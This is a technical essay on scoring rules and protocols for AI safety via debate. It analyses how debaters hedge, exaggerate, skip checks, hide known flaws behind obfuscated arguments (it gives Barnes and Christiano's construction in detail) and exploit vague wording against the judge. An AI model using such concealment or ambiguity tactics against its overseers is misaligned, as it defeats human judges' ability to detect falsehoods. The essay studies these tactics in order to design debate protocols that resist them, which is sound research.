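Even a small prize for winning can give the first forecaster a reason to exaggerate. Going just above 90% worsens its expected Brier score by slightly more than 0.01 but raises its chance of winning by 60 percentage points. Exaggerating is therefore worthwhile if winning is worth more than about 0.017 on the Brier scale.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, analysed forecasters who care about both a proper score and beating a rival. They found that such forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to zero or one than they believe. Well-calibrated forecasters will then look overconfident to anyone who takes their reports at face value, although a reader who knows about the incentive can correct for it.

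People respond to this incentive. Kaggle, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, held one in 2017 on forecasting American college basketball results. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, said he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries. He then looked for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

A bonus for winning would cancel out a tendency to hedge only by luck, because the contest's effect depends on the opponent's report, while the effect of risk aversion depends mainly on the debater's own belief. A contest over several subclaims can also reward hedging directly. Suppose a debater leads by 0.2 on total Brier score with one subclaim left, which it believes is 90% likely, and its opponent is going to say 50%. If the leader says 90% and the subclaim is false, it loses 0.56 relative to the opponent and therefore loses the contest. If it also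 says 50%, it is certain to win. Irving and colleagues expected the opposite behavior, a reckless gamble, from a debater that is behind.

#### Keeping the competition without the distortion

In *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) reward each forecaster according to the difference between its own score and the average score of the others. With two debaters, this is the difference between their scores. A debater can't change its opponent's score through its own report, so honesty remains optimal. But this argument fails if a debater can influence its opponent's answer, because misleading the opponent would also raise the difference.

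Some designers will want a single winner anyway. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule for choosing one can always make honesty strictly best. Such a rule has only a few possible results, but a forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, so some different reports must do equally well. They propose choosing the winner by a lottery weighted by relative scores. With two forecasters, each wins with probability one half plus half the difference between its score and the other's. In the example above, the forecaster that believes 80% expects to win 50.5% of the time if it reports 80% and 49.4% if it reports 95%.

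However, a lottery on one claim is barely better than a coin flip at finding the more accurate forecaster. Witkowski and colleagues show that, under mild technical conditions, no other mechanism that gives forecasters an incentive to report honestly does better with two forecasters and one event. For independent events, they hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The probability of choosing the better forecaster then approaches 1 as the number of events grows. For training AI debaters, it's simpler to use the score difference as the reward without picking a winner.

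### Persuading the judge

A debater's stake in the outcome can also distort its forecasts. Suppose it will get a bonus if a claim proves true. If the debater maximises its expected total, the bonus doesn't change its best report, because the report can't affect the bonus. But a risk-averse debater can use the score as insurance by reporting a lower probability, which earns it more from the score if the claim is false and the bonus doesn't come. Armantier and Treich gave some of their participants a bonus when the event happened, and these participants reported lower probabilities, especially for likely events.

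Some participants could also bet on the events. In theory, if the bet pays even money, a risk-averse agent will report 50% over a range of beliefs and adjust only the size of the bet. The participants' behaviour was less clear-cut. They tended to bet heavily on likely events while lowering the probabilities they reported, and their reports flattened somewhat near 50%. A debater that argues for a claim and also gives a probability for it can do much the same thing. It can argue strongly for the claim but report a lower probability, which limits its loss if the claim proves false.

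A debater can benefit from hedging without being risk-averse if the report itself helps it win. Suppose its argument needs a step that it knows is 5% likely to be true. It can report 5%, 50% or 95%, and these reports win over the judge with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. The win probabilities are invented, but a judge could plausibly be more impressed by a debater who reports more confidence in the step. The debater's reward is 1 for a win, minus λ times its Brier penalty, where λ is a weight the designer chooses.

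The expected Brier penalties are 0.0475 for the honest answer, 0.25 for the hedge and 0.8575 for the lie.

| Weight λ | Says 5% | Says 50% | Says 95% | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.01 | −0.10 | −0.92 | 5% |

The hedge beats the lie when 0.4 − 0.25λ > 0.8 − 0.8575λ, or when λ is above about 0.66. It beats honesty when 0.4 − 0.25λ > 0.1 − 0.0475λ, or when λ is below about 1.48. Between these values the debater hedges, because the penalty is large enough to stop it from lying but too small to make it honest. A designer who gradually raised the penalty from zero would see the confident falsehoods disappear and might think the problem was solved.

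That is still an improvement for the judge, because an answer of 50% is less misleading than 95% if the judge takes the numbers at face value. But a debater who believed the step was 95% likely would say 95% at any weight, since the honest answer would also be the most persuasive. The judge would therefore get accurate numbers except on the shaky step, where it most needs help and the debater hedges.

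How much a debater gains by hedging also depends on the judge. If the judge were more suspicious of a 50% answer, so that it won less than 27.5% of the time, no value of λ would make it the best of the three answers. As λ rose, the debater would switch directly from the lie to the truth. But a debater that answered 50% because it didn't know would also win less often.

When the debater can report any probability, no finite weight λ on the Brier score makes it completely honest. Suppose the judge's chance of being persuaded rises in a straight line, from 0.1 for a report of 5% to 0.8 for a report of 95%. The slope is about 0.78, and the debater's best report is its belief plus 0.39/λ. A debater that believes 5% reports 44% with λ = 1 and 9% with λ = 10. Some shift always benefits the debater because the Brier score barely penalises small shifts, while the gain in persuasion is proportional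 to the size of the shift. A judge who knew the slope and the weight could subtract the shift, much as Lichtendahl and Winkler's reader corrects for exaggeration, but a real judge is unlikely to know the slope.

A very large λ reduces the problem, but it also makes the debate mostly a forecasting exercise, with little reward left for a convincing argument. Another option is to have the probabilities stated by someone whose case doesn't depend on them. Prover-estimator debate moves in this direction.

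### When finding out costs more than it pays

In all these cases the debater hides something it knows, but it may also avoid learning it in the first place. Suppose a debater starts at 50% on a step, and checking the step would move its belief to 30% or 70%, with equal chances. The check would lower its expected Brier penalty from 0.25 to 0.21. If checking loses the debater more than that 0.04 elsewhere, it does better to skip the check and say 50%. The loss might come from a penalty for long answers, or from using computation that would have helped with another part of the argument.

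The debater believes 50%, so no proper score can penalize this answer as a misreport. By the usual definition, it is honest uncertainty. But the judge learns nothing from it, and a different reward would have produced a better answer.

Multiplying the score by a large number would make the check worthwhile, but it would also raise the noise and the largest possible penalty. It is more useful to fix the range of the score, say from 0 to 1, and look for the proper rule that rewards effort most. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem, motivated by students who mark each other's work. The aim is to maximize how much the expected score for doing the reading exceeds the expected score for reporting what everybody knew beforehand.

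For a single claim, their best rule is V-shaped. The forecaster's expected score, plotted against its belief, is lowest at the prior (the probability it would give without any effort) and rises on both sides. With a prior of 50%, the rule gives a score of 1 if the report is on the correct side of 50% and 0 otherwise. A debater's expected score is 0.5 if it doesn't check the claim and 0.7 if it does. Checking therefore raises the expected score by 0.2, five times as much as under the Brier score.

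With a prior of 50%, the V-shaped score is the zero–one score described earlier, so it rewards looking but not a precise report of what the debater found. Danz and colleagues' advice to ask coarse questions leads to a similar trade-off. Li and colleagues note that adding a little of a strictly proper score restores the preference for honesty. In the example, checking still raises the expected score by 0.184 under a mixture of 90% V-shaped score and 10% Brier score. But a debater that then believes 70% would lose less than 0.004 by saying 51%, so even a slight persuasive advantage could outweigh the loss.

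The V-shaped rule also requires the designer to know the prior. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) describes the rule as a choice between two bets that are equally attractive to someone who has made no effort. If a step initially has a 10% chance of being false, the bets could pay 1 if it is false or 1/9 if it is true. Suppose a check raises the chance of a flaw to 30% one time in five, and otherwise lowers it to 5%. The check then raises the debater's expected score by about 0.044, compared with 0.01 under the Brier score. If the designer wrongly put the tip of the V at 50%, the check would add nothing, because the debater would bet on "true" whatever the result.

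Even the best rule, the V-shaped one, gives a debater little reason to check a step that looks nearly certain. Under this rule, a check that settles whether the step is correct raises the expected score by the prior probability of the less likely outcome. In the hundred-step argument with one hidden flaw, each step has a 0.01 chance of being the flawed one, so checking a step adds only 0.01.

Li and colleagues found that the quadratic (Brier) score can be arbitrarily far from the best rule for a known prior, but is within a constant factor of the best a designer can do without knowing the prior. This is a fairly good argument for using the Brier score by default and the V-shaped rule only where past debates give a reliable estimate of how often similar steps hold.

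#### Repeated checks and many subclaims

A debater may also have to decide how long to keep looking for evidence. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg studied this in 2021, in work that forms a chapter of *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024). In their model, an expert has to forecast tomorrow's flip of a biased coin and can flip it as often as it likes today, at a fixed cost per flip. Each extra flip helps less than the one before. If every bias is equally likely at first and a flip costs 0.001, an expert scored with the Brier score stops after 11 flips, when its estimate of the bias is still typically off by about 11 percentage points.

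Neyman and colleagues derived an index that measures how large the expert's expected error will be under any proper score, and found the score with the lowest index. That score therefore rewards precision, not only being on the correct side of the prior. Li and colleagues note that the result concerns the limit in which each flip takes almost no effort. It is less informative about a debater that faces a single check that takes a lot of effort.

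Debates usually contain many subclaims, and averaging the scores for each one can reward effort very poorly. Suppose a debater starts at 50% on every step of a ten-step argument, and reading through it gives a 10% chance of learning the truth about each step. If the ten steps are scored with V-shaped rules and averaged, reading raises the expected score by only 0.05. Li and colleagues suggest letting the forecaster choose, after doing the work, which claim counts. The debater then has about a 65% chance of knowing at least one answer, and reading raises the expected score by about 0.33.

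*Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) covers cases where the debater can decide separately whether to check each step. If checking a step takes effort c and reveals the answer with probability p, the score must have a range of at least 2c/p to make the check worthwhile. For example, if c is 0.05 and p is 0.5, the range must be at least 0.2. With a prior of 50%, the Brier score would need twice that range.

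Letting the debater choose its best claim for scoring does not discourage it from hedging on the others. Once it has found one step it is sure about, it can say 50% for the other nine without lowering its score, even if it knows something about them. A later extension of Li and colleagues' work requires the forecaster to get several claims right instead of one, which would leave less room to hedge but still leave the remaining claims unscored.

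## How can a judge tell evasion from honest uncertainty when the flaw is hidden?

A debater that doesn't say which step of an argument is wrong may be hiding something, or it may not know. Obfuscated arguments make honest ignorance common, because a debater can build one that leaves an honest opponent with only the same mild doubt about every step.

### How to hide a flaw

In Barnes and Christiano's RSA-2048 example, the dishonest debater's two steps are "no prime factor below X" and "none above X". The debater picks X so that both sides find the steps equally likely to hold.

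Taken literally, this split doesn't quite work, because the honest debater always knows which step to object to. RSA-2048 is the product of two large primes, one below its square root and one above. If X is below the square root, the larger prime makes the second step false. If X is above it, the smaller prime makes the first step false. The dishonest debater can avoid this by arguing only about factors up to the square root, since every composite number has a prime factor in that range. RSA-2048 has exactly one there, so exactly one step is false, and an opponent who could keep picking the false step as the range narrowed would eventually factor the number.

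Nobody can do that yet. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that RSA-2048 is still out of reach for classical computers, although an Anthropic researcher used the AI model Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, a much smaller number of the same kind. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that social media claims in late 2026 that RSA encryption had been broken were false.

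The honest debater can make its own argument that the number isn't prime, using a quick test and a proof that the test is reliable. But the dishonest debater can reply that this proof must contain a mistake it can't locate. The judge then has two arguments, each opposed by a debater who slightly doubts every step but can't identify a bad one.

In this case the judge has a way to decide. Checking the proof is much easier than finding the factors, so a mistake in the proof would probably have been found. Failing to find one is therefore evidence that the proof is sound, while failing to find a factor is not evidence that none exists. Barnes and Christiano worry about arguments where the honest debater can't make this point, or can't get the judge to accept it.

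They give a general recipe for building these arguments. The dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to help support the answer. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends both in the same way. After many rounds, it is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

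#### Two levels of the construction in formal logic

Let F be the false claim that the dishonest debater must defend. The notation P ⇒ Q means "if P, then Q", which is false only when P is true and Q is false.

At the first level, the debater argues for a false statement F by picking a statement A that is 50% likely to be true and claiming both A and A ⇒ F. Because F is false, exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the false claim is A ⇒ F; otherwise, it is A. An opponent who can't tell whether A is true can honestly give each claim only a 50% chance of being true.

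At the second level, the debater picks two more such statements, B and C, and makes four claims:

- **1.1:** B ⇒ A
- **1.2:** (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- **2.1:** C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- **2.2:** (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

The first two together establish A, and the last two establish A ⇒ F. Again exactly one is false, and which one depends on A, B and C.

| A | B | C | The false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Either | True | 2.1 |
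| True | Either | False | 2.2 |
| False | True | Either | 1.1 |
| False | False | Either | 1.2 |

In the first row, for instance, A is true, so claims 1.1 and 1.2 are true because their conclusions are true. Claim 2.1 is false because it leads from a true statement, C, to a false one, A ⇒ F. Claim 2.2 is true because its premise, 2.1, is false. If A, B and C are independent, each row has a probability of 25%, and the honest answer is 75% for every claim.

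The claim B ⇒ A is always true when A is true and true half the time when A is false, as the recipe requires. The debater could have supported A more simply with B and B ⇒ A, but B might be false even when A is true, which would add an unnecessary false step to a sound part of the argument.

Each further level doubles the number of claims and still leaves exactly one false. After seven levels there are 128 claims, and the honest answer for each is 99.2%. So a debater that says 50% about each of two steps and one that says 99.2% about each of 128 may both believe that the argument is wrong somewhere. How much the honest answer looks like a hedge depends on how finely the opponent divided the argument.

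### Ten steps, one of them false

Suppose an argument has ten steps and both debaters know that exactly one is false. An honest debater that can't find the false step gives each step a 90% chance of being true. It gets a Brier penalty of 0.01 on each of the nine true steps and 0.81 on the false one, for a mean of 0.09. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the general case, in which a debater facing q subclaims gives each a 1/q chance of being the false one.

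Now suppose the debater knows that step seven is the false one and wants to hide it. It can also say 90% for every step and get the same mean penalty of 0.09. If it had truthfully given 0% to step seven and 100% to the rest, its penalty would have been zero.

A proper score therefore penalises concealment, but a debater may still have some other reason to hide what it knows, such as a better chance of persuading the judge. The judge can't detect this from the debater's answers, because it gives the same probabilities as a debater that is honestly uncertain. The two also get the same score, even if someone later reveals which step was false. They differ only in the score they could have had, and working that out requires knowing what each debater knew.

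Partial knowledge is even easier to hide. Suppose a debater has narrowed the flaw down to k of the ten steps. If it gives each of those steps a 1 − 1/k probability of being correct and every other step 100%, its total Brier penalty is 1 − 1/k. The table compares this penalty with the log score.

| Steps still under suspicion | Answer for each | Total Brier penalty | Total log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
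| 10 | 90% | 0.90 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.80 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

A debater that has ruled out five of ten steps could halve the judge's search, but saying so cuts its Brier penalty by only a ninth, compared with nearly a quarter for its log penalty. The gap is wider for longer arguments. Narrowing the flaw from 100 steps to ten lowers the total Brier penalty from 0.99 to 0.90, and the log penalty from 5.60 to 3.25. The log score therefore seems the better choice where flaws are hard to find, although a debater that is 100% confident a step is sound receives an infinite penalty if that step contains the flaw.

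### Asking for the joint belief

Ten answers of 90% also leave out whether the whole argument holds, which the judge most needs to know. A judge who treats the steps as independent will multiply the answers and get 35%, but the debater knows the right figure is zero. A debater who thinks the steps are either all sound or all flawed could give the same ten answers and believe the argument has a 90% chance of holding. The ten numbers alone are therefore compatible with any probability from 0% to 90% that the argument holds.

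Barnes and Christiano's fix for two dependent claims, conditioning each answer on the earlier ones, also works for ten steps. The honest debater gives 90% to step one. If step one holds, the flaw is among the other nine, so step two gets eight ninths, or 89%. The remaining answers, each on the assumption that all the earlier steps hold, are 88%, 86%, 83%, 80%, 75%, 67%, 50% and finally 0%. The first nine look like ordinary uncertainty, but the product of all ten is zero, so the debater has committed itself to the view that the argument fails. (In prover-estimator debate, the estimator conveys the same information by giving a joint distribution over all the subclaims.)

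A judge can catch a debater that gives the same answer to everything by asking how likely each step is to be correct if the earlier steps hold. If the debater says that the argument is flawed, but gives step ten a 90% chance of being correct if the other nine hold, it has contradicted itself. It also does worse on the log score. Scoring stops at the flaw, because a conditional answer counts only if the earlier steps hold. The honest debater's total penalty is then ln 10, or 2.30, wherever the flaw is, while a debater that says 90% every time gets an average of 2.78.

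The test doesn't catch a debater that knows where the flaw is but works out what an ignorant debater would say and gives the same ten answers. The debater takes a penalty of 2.30 when it could have had zero, but the judge sees a coherent set of beliefs. A middling joint belief doesn't prove evasion either, since a debater may honestly be unsure whether the argument has a flaw at all.

Asking debaters to stake something on a step has the same limitation. Under the rules used for the 2020 debates, a debater could give up a small part of its score to choose the next step to dispute. Barnes explained in an interview with Filan (2021) that a debater that knows where the mistake is can accept this loss, because it recovers the points once it has exposed the mistake. A debater that doesn't know will hesitate to give up points, but so will one that knows and would rather not say.

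#### Sound arguments under the same attack

The judge faces a similar difficulty when the argument is sound. A dishonest opponent can give the same series of answers, ending in 0%, and say that it can't find the flaw. On a training question with a known answer, the calibration score would penalize that final 0% heavily. On a question that nobody can check, the judge can only look at some of the steps. Those steps will all be right if the argument is sound, but almost every step in an obfuscated argument will be right too.

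If one of an argument's hundred steps is false, the judge has to check 95 of them at random for a 95% chance of finding it. At that point, as Barnes and Christiano note, the debaters might as well write out their arguments in full and let a model trained to imitate a human checker read everything. Sampling works much better for an argument with some redundancy. If the argument fails only when at least ten of its hundred steps are false, 25 random checks give a 95% chance of finding a false one when it does fail.

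Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can verify only arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors, and they believe many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept a similar limit. Their protocol rejects fragile arguments, even correct ones, because it can't distinguish them from false ones.

### The 2020 physics debates

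Barnes and Christiano met this problem in debates between humans. People who knew a fair amount of physics debated physics questions in front of judges who knew little. One question was about how the water level changes when icebergs with different things frozen inside them melt. The first judges, recruited online, were often inattentive or reasoned poorly. The team then accepted only people who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debates would still be beyond their knowledge of physics.

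The obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote for these questions branch repeatedly, and at the early branches it isn't clear which half contains the mistake. They saw no easy way to find the mistake without reading every step. The honest arguments were not obviously different. Two of them had reached about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument laid out.

The log score helps explain why the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side in these arguments, where the debaters never differed by more than about four percentage points on a final step. Suppose the honest debater says 99.9% and the dishonest one says 96%. The honest debater scores 0.04 more than its opponent if the step is true, but 3.69 less if it is false. Its expected score is therefore higher only if the judge's own probability that the step is true is above 98.9%. Under the Brier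 score the threshold would be about 98%, which is hardly easier for a layperson judging a physics problem to reach.

Small disagreements like this can add up to a large one. A debater that gave 96% to each of 30 independent steps would be giving the whole argument a 29% chance of holding. The judge would have to decide between 29% and near certainty without seeing the two sides clearly disagree on any step.

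Barnes told Filan that the team hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can win with such arguments. They had written some, "eyeballed" them and concluded that a practised debater could probably get good at it. Barnes also said that an argument about mechanics may look fishy to someone who knows the subject, for example because the debater avoids a simpler argument about energy, but that in quantum physics Barnes would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

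A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post noted that in one example, about a ball attached to a pole, the honest debater had doubted every part of the argument equally, as one would expect from somebody who knew only that the conclusion was false. The commenter asked whether other experts had seen the transcripts and tried to find the flaw. Barnes replied that the team hadn't tried this systematically and would be excited to see it done, but that AI models might be capable of this strategy even if people aren't naturally very good at it.

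The objection is a good one, because an expert who has searched long and found nothing will express equal doubt, and so will somebody who never looked. The experiment the commenter had in mind would help to tell them apart. If fresh experts usually picked the half of the argument that contained the flaw, equal doubt from the original debater would suggest laziness or concealment, but if they did no better than chance, the debater's doubt would look honest.

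The commenter also suggested that the honest debater could open a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but expected the honest debater to have trouble defending its suspicion. The suspicion might rest on having solved many physics problems and feeling that this approach will get messy, which a judge without that experience can't check. More generally, Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write out an argument that shows a layperson why. A debater can therefore be honest, and right about the conclusion, and still have nothing useful to say about the individual steps.

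Evidence from outside the debate may help the judge more. A designer could plant errors in sound arguments and measure how often the debater finds them. If it finds nine in ten, an honest debater should report equal doubt on only about one flawed argument in ten. A debater that reports equal doubt on half of them is probably hiding something, although the judge still won't know in which debates. This comparison is fair only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, but an opponent who follows Barnes and Christiano's recipe picks subclaims that the debater can't settle.

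## Can vague subclaims escape the score?

A debater can hedge in words as well as in numbers. In an argument about whether a melting iceberg raises the water level, it might claim with 95% confidence that displacement affects the result. Claims this vague nearly always count as true, so the debater stays well calibrated. Its probabilities are also sharp, meaning far from 50%, and it receives a Brier penalty of only 0.0025 for each true claim. The debater scores well without helping the judge decide whether the water level rises.

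Raising the penalty for inaccurate probabilities can make vague wording more attractive. The earlier debater needs a step that it knows is only 5% likely to be true. It scores 1 for a win and loses λ times its Brier penalty. If it honestly says 5%, it wins with probability 0.1. Suppose it can instead use a vague version of the step that a scorer will always count as true, and that rating this version at 95% lets it win with probability 0.4. With λ = 2, the vague step scores about 0.40 on average and the honest one about 0.01. With λ = 10, the averages are about 0.38 and −0.38. The honest score drops so much because the 5% step is occasionally true, and the debater then takes a large penalty.

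### The iceberg debates

Barnes and colleagues saw this in their debates between people. Once stricter rules made it harder to dodge questions, the dishonest side began to exploit ambiguous wording in its subclaims.

In one debate, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces (pushes aside) more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice and the air inside it. The ice alone does displace more water once the air has gone, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. The tub would overflow if the ice and air together displaced more water, but they don't, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.

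| Meaning of "the iceberg" | "Its displacement increases" | "If its displacement increases, the water spills over" |
|---|---|---|
| Ice alone | True | False |
| Ice and air | False | True |

If the opponent disputes the increase, the debater says it meant the ice alone, and if the opponent disputes the spill, the debater says it meant the ice and air. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a safer one when challenged.

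The honest debater can point out the switch, but explaining it uses up scarce space, and in practice this didn't work reliably. "Displacement" could also refer to air instead of water, and "weight" could include or exclude the very slight lift the iceberg gets from the surrounding air. Barnes and colleagues considered these fairly easy concepts and expected much worse trouble with unfamiliar ones.

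### How should a scorer rule on a vague claim?

The debaters didn't put probabilities on these two steps, but suppose the dishonest one had given each 95%. Its total Brier penalty would depend on how the scorer treats ambiguity.

| Ruling | Total penalty | Evasion it invites |
|---|---|---|
| One meaning, fixed for both steps | 0.905 | Looking for words the scorer forgot to fix |
| Lenient: true if any reasonable reading is true | 0.005 | Claims with at least one true reading |
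| Strict: true only if every reasonable reading is true | 1.805 | Claims too weak to dispute, and far-fetched readings of the opponent's claims |
| Unresolvable: no score | None | Vague wording wherever the debater is unsure |

The lenient ruling lets the debater get both steps accepted even though no single meaning makes both true. The strict ruling prevents that, but it also penalizes an honest debater whenever an opponent can find an odd reading, such as one that depends on the air's slight lift on the iceberg. A debater that both writes and rates its claims can also exploit the strict ruling by writing an ambiguous claim, giving it a 5% probability, and getting a nearly perfect score when the scorer counts it as false. Having one debater write the claims and another rate them, as in prover-estimator debate, prevents this.

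Leaving vague claims unscored lets a debater choose which of its beliefs are tested. Suppose it believes five claims at 95% and five at 60%. If it states all ten clearly, its expected Brier penalty averages 0.14. If it states the five uncertain ones vaguely and the scorer leaves them out, the average falls to 0.05. A penalty of 0.25 for every unresolvable claim would remove the gain, because an honest answer never has a higher expected penalty than that, but it would also penalize honest debaters for accidental ambiguity. Rewarding improvement on the judge's prior works better. An unresolvable claim then earns zero, and an honest answer never has a negative expected reward by the debater's own estimate. A debater that gains by persuading the judge may still prefer to be vague, though.

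A scorer might also count an ambiguous claim as half true. The debater can then say 50% and get a perfect Brier score, so this ruling directly rewards the answer the designer wanted to discourage.

Barnes and Christiano avoided some of these difficulties by asking which of two answers to a question is better, not whether a claim is true. They give "The King of France is bald" as an example of a claim whose truth value is unclear. But if a calibration score uses the judge's preference between two answers as its outcome, debaters can word their answers to suit the judge.

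### Fixing the meaning in advance

Forecasters often check questions with the clairvoyance test. A question passes if somebody who could see every relevant fact, including future ones, could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will Waymo expand to London?" fails because, as FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* explains, the driverless-car company could "expand" by issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, and these could happen months apart.

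Barnes and Christiano used a person for a similar purpose. When their physics problems left debaters unsure what to assume, the debaters could ask a "question-definer", who decided what the original problem meant. The question-definer knew about as much physics as the judges and could read similar problems to learn which simplifications were normal. This person saw neither the debate nor the answer, so had little opportunity to favour one side.

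That settles what the original question means, but the iceberg debater's ambiguity came from a subclaim it introduced itself. A question-definer would have to decide what new terms mean throughout the debate, including technical terms that a layperson may not understand well enough to define.

Precise wording also takes space. "The iceberg's displacement increases" has 36 characters, while "The volume below the waterline of the ice plus any air inside it grows when the air escapes" has 91. Barnes and colleagues allowed 250 characters for a debater's main claim and all its supporting claims together, so two or three definitions could leave no room for the argument. A longer limit would help in the iceberg example, but the judge can read only a limited amount, and some concepts need pages of explanation.

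### Cross-examining earlier copies

The debaters can instead settle what a statement means only when a dispute depends on it. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't choose a meaning to suit whichever part of the argument is under attack. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, and the opponent chooses which exchanges to show the judge.

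In the iceberg debate, the honest debater could ask whether "displacement" covers the ice and air or only the ice. If the copy says only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says both, the honest debater replies that the air escapes rather than sinking lower. If the copy refuses to choose, the honest debater can rephrase the question and show the judge a quotation as evidence of evasion.

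In the prime-counting debate, the dishonest debater claimed there were two primes "between 5 and 10". Under cross-examination, it said this meant above 5 and up to 10. The claim was false because the only prime in that range is 7. Including 5 would have made the claim true, but the debater's ranges would then have overlapped, and the opponent could have challenged how their counts were added.

Barnes and colleagues also considered a debater that avoids committing to any claim. Asked whether C is true, it may say that the question is badly framed. It then shouldn't be able to rely on C later, because the opponent can quote that answer. A designer could extend this rule to probabilities, so that a debater that rates C at 50% can't later argue as if C were almost certain. But the rule only hurts a debater that needs C. A debater trying to cast doubt on someone else's argument can be non-committal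 about everything without being penalized by it. In prover-estimator debate, that would be the estimator, so something else has to discourage it from giving non-committal answers.

#### Why copies help in theory

Irving and colleagues showed that an idealised debate can settle problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. According to Barnes and colleagues, cross-examination extends this to NEXP, a class thought to be much larger, which includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check.

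The paper's example is a computation with exponentially many steps, whose intermediate states are too large for the judge to read. The dishonest debater gives a false final state and describes the intermediate states only vaguely. If there are no copies of this debater to question, it can keep changing what its descriptions meant, and no short series of questions will locate the mistake. With copies, the honest debater can ask for single bits of any intermediate state. If the copies answer consistently, they have in effect committed to every state in the computation. The honest debater can then pick the half of the computation that contains an error, and repeat this until the dispute is about one step that involves only a few bits. If the dishonest debater changes one of those bits at the end, a copy from the start of the debate will contradict it.

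The proof assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and can predict each other's answers. Real debaters may not find the faulty half even when every word has a fixed meaning, which is the same problem of hidden flaws.

#### Where it could fail

The rules let a debater ask a question around ten times and choose which answer to show. This puts an honest debater whose answers vary at a disadvantage. If a copy of that debater gives a stray answer 5% of the time, ten attempts will produce at least one stray answer 40% of the time. Showing the judge how often each answer came up would reduce this problem.

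Barnes and colleagues also worried that training might be unstable. A debater benefits if its copies agree with each other and its opponent can't predict them, but the opponent is also a copy. They compared this to team rock-paper-scissors in which teammates must make the same move, all players are identical, and nobody can communicate secretly. They thought this game had no equilibrium, meaning that some player would always want to change strategy.

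People can't be copied, so for them they suggested teams of two. A teammate who has seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answers the same question, and an opponent tries to tell that answer from the debater's own. They hadn't tested this. Language models are much easier to copy, and the idea is still being discussed. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a LessWrong post, recommends learning from competitive policy debate because debaters are gaming the existing AI protocols. In policy debate, cross-examination is a separate part of the contest.

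### Requiring that a subclaim matter

A claim can have one clear meaning and still be useless. "The iceberg contains ice" would pass any clairvoyance test, and a debater could improve its score by padding an argument with such claims. The judge therefore also needs to know how much a subclaim, if true, would change the probability of the parent claim it supports.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, measured this for forecasting questions. For a parent claim U and a subclaim c, their "value of information" is

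P(c) × KL(U given c, U) + P(not c) × KL(U given not c, U),

where KL is the distance used for the log score. It is the average improvement in the log score on the parent claim that someone expects from learning whether the subclaim is true.

The table applies the measure to invented numbers. In the first two rows, the parent claim is that the water spills over. The last two rows use a different parent claim, which has one indispensable step.

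| Subclaim | Chance it is true | Parent if true | Parent if false | Value (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice and air together displace more water | 50% | 95% | 5% | 0.49 |
| Displacement affects the result | 95% | 51% | 31% | 0.004 |
| Indispensable step, already trusted | 99% | 90% | 0% | 0.02 |
| The same step, still in doubt | 50% | 90% | 0% | 0.53 |

The vague claim about displacement is worth less than a hundredth as much as the precise one. But the indispensable step also has a low value for anyone who already trusts it, because they expect to learn little from it. A test based on the debater's own beliefs would therefore reject the steps the debater had the best reason to be sure of. Using the judge's beliefs from before the debate avoids this. Using the gap between the parent claim's two probabilities would also work, since it is 90 percentage points in the last two rows.

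McCaslin and colleagues used the measure to compare questions written to be informative with popular ones. They interviewed 24 experts and skilled forecasters to produce questions bearing on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then had eight skilled forecasters rate a selection of them alongside popular questions from forecasting websites. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. The best question from the interviews had 6.34% of the maximum possible value, compared with 0.28% for the best popular one. Eight raters is a small sample, these were unusually hard forecasts, and the websites weren't trying to collect questions that were informative in this sense. Still, the result suggests that a question can be popular without being very informative about a larger issue.

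Testing subclaims one at a time can discard useful ones. Suppose the parent claim is true when exactly one of two independent subclaims is true, and each has a 50% chance of being true. Learning whether just one of them is true leaves the parent at 50%, so each has a value of zero when tested alone, even though knowing both would determine whether the parent is true.

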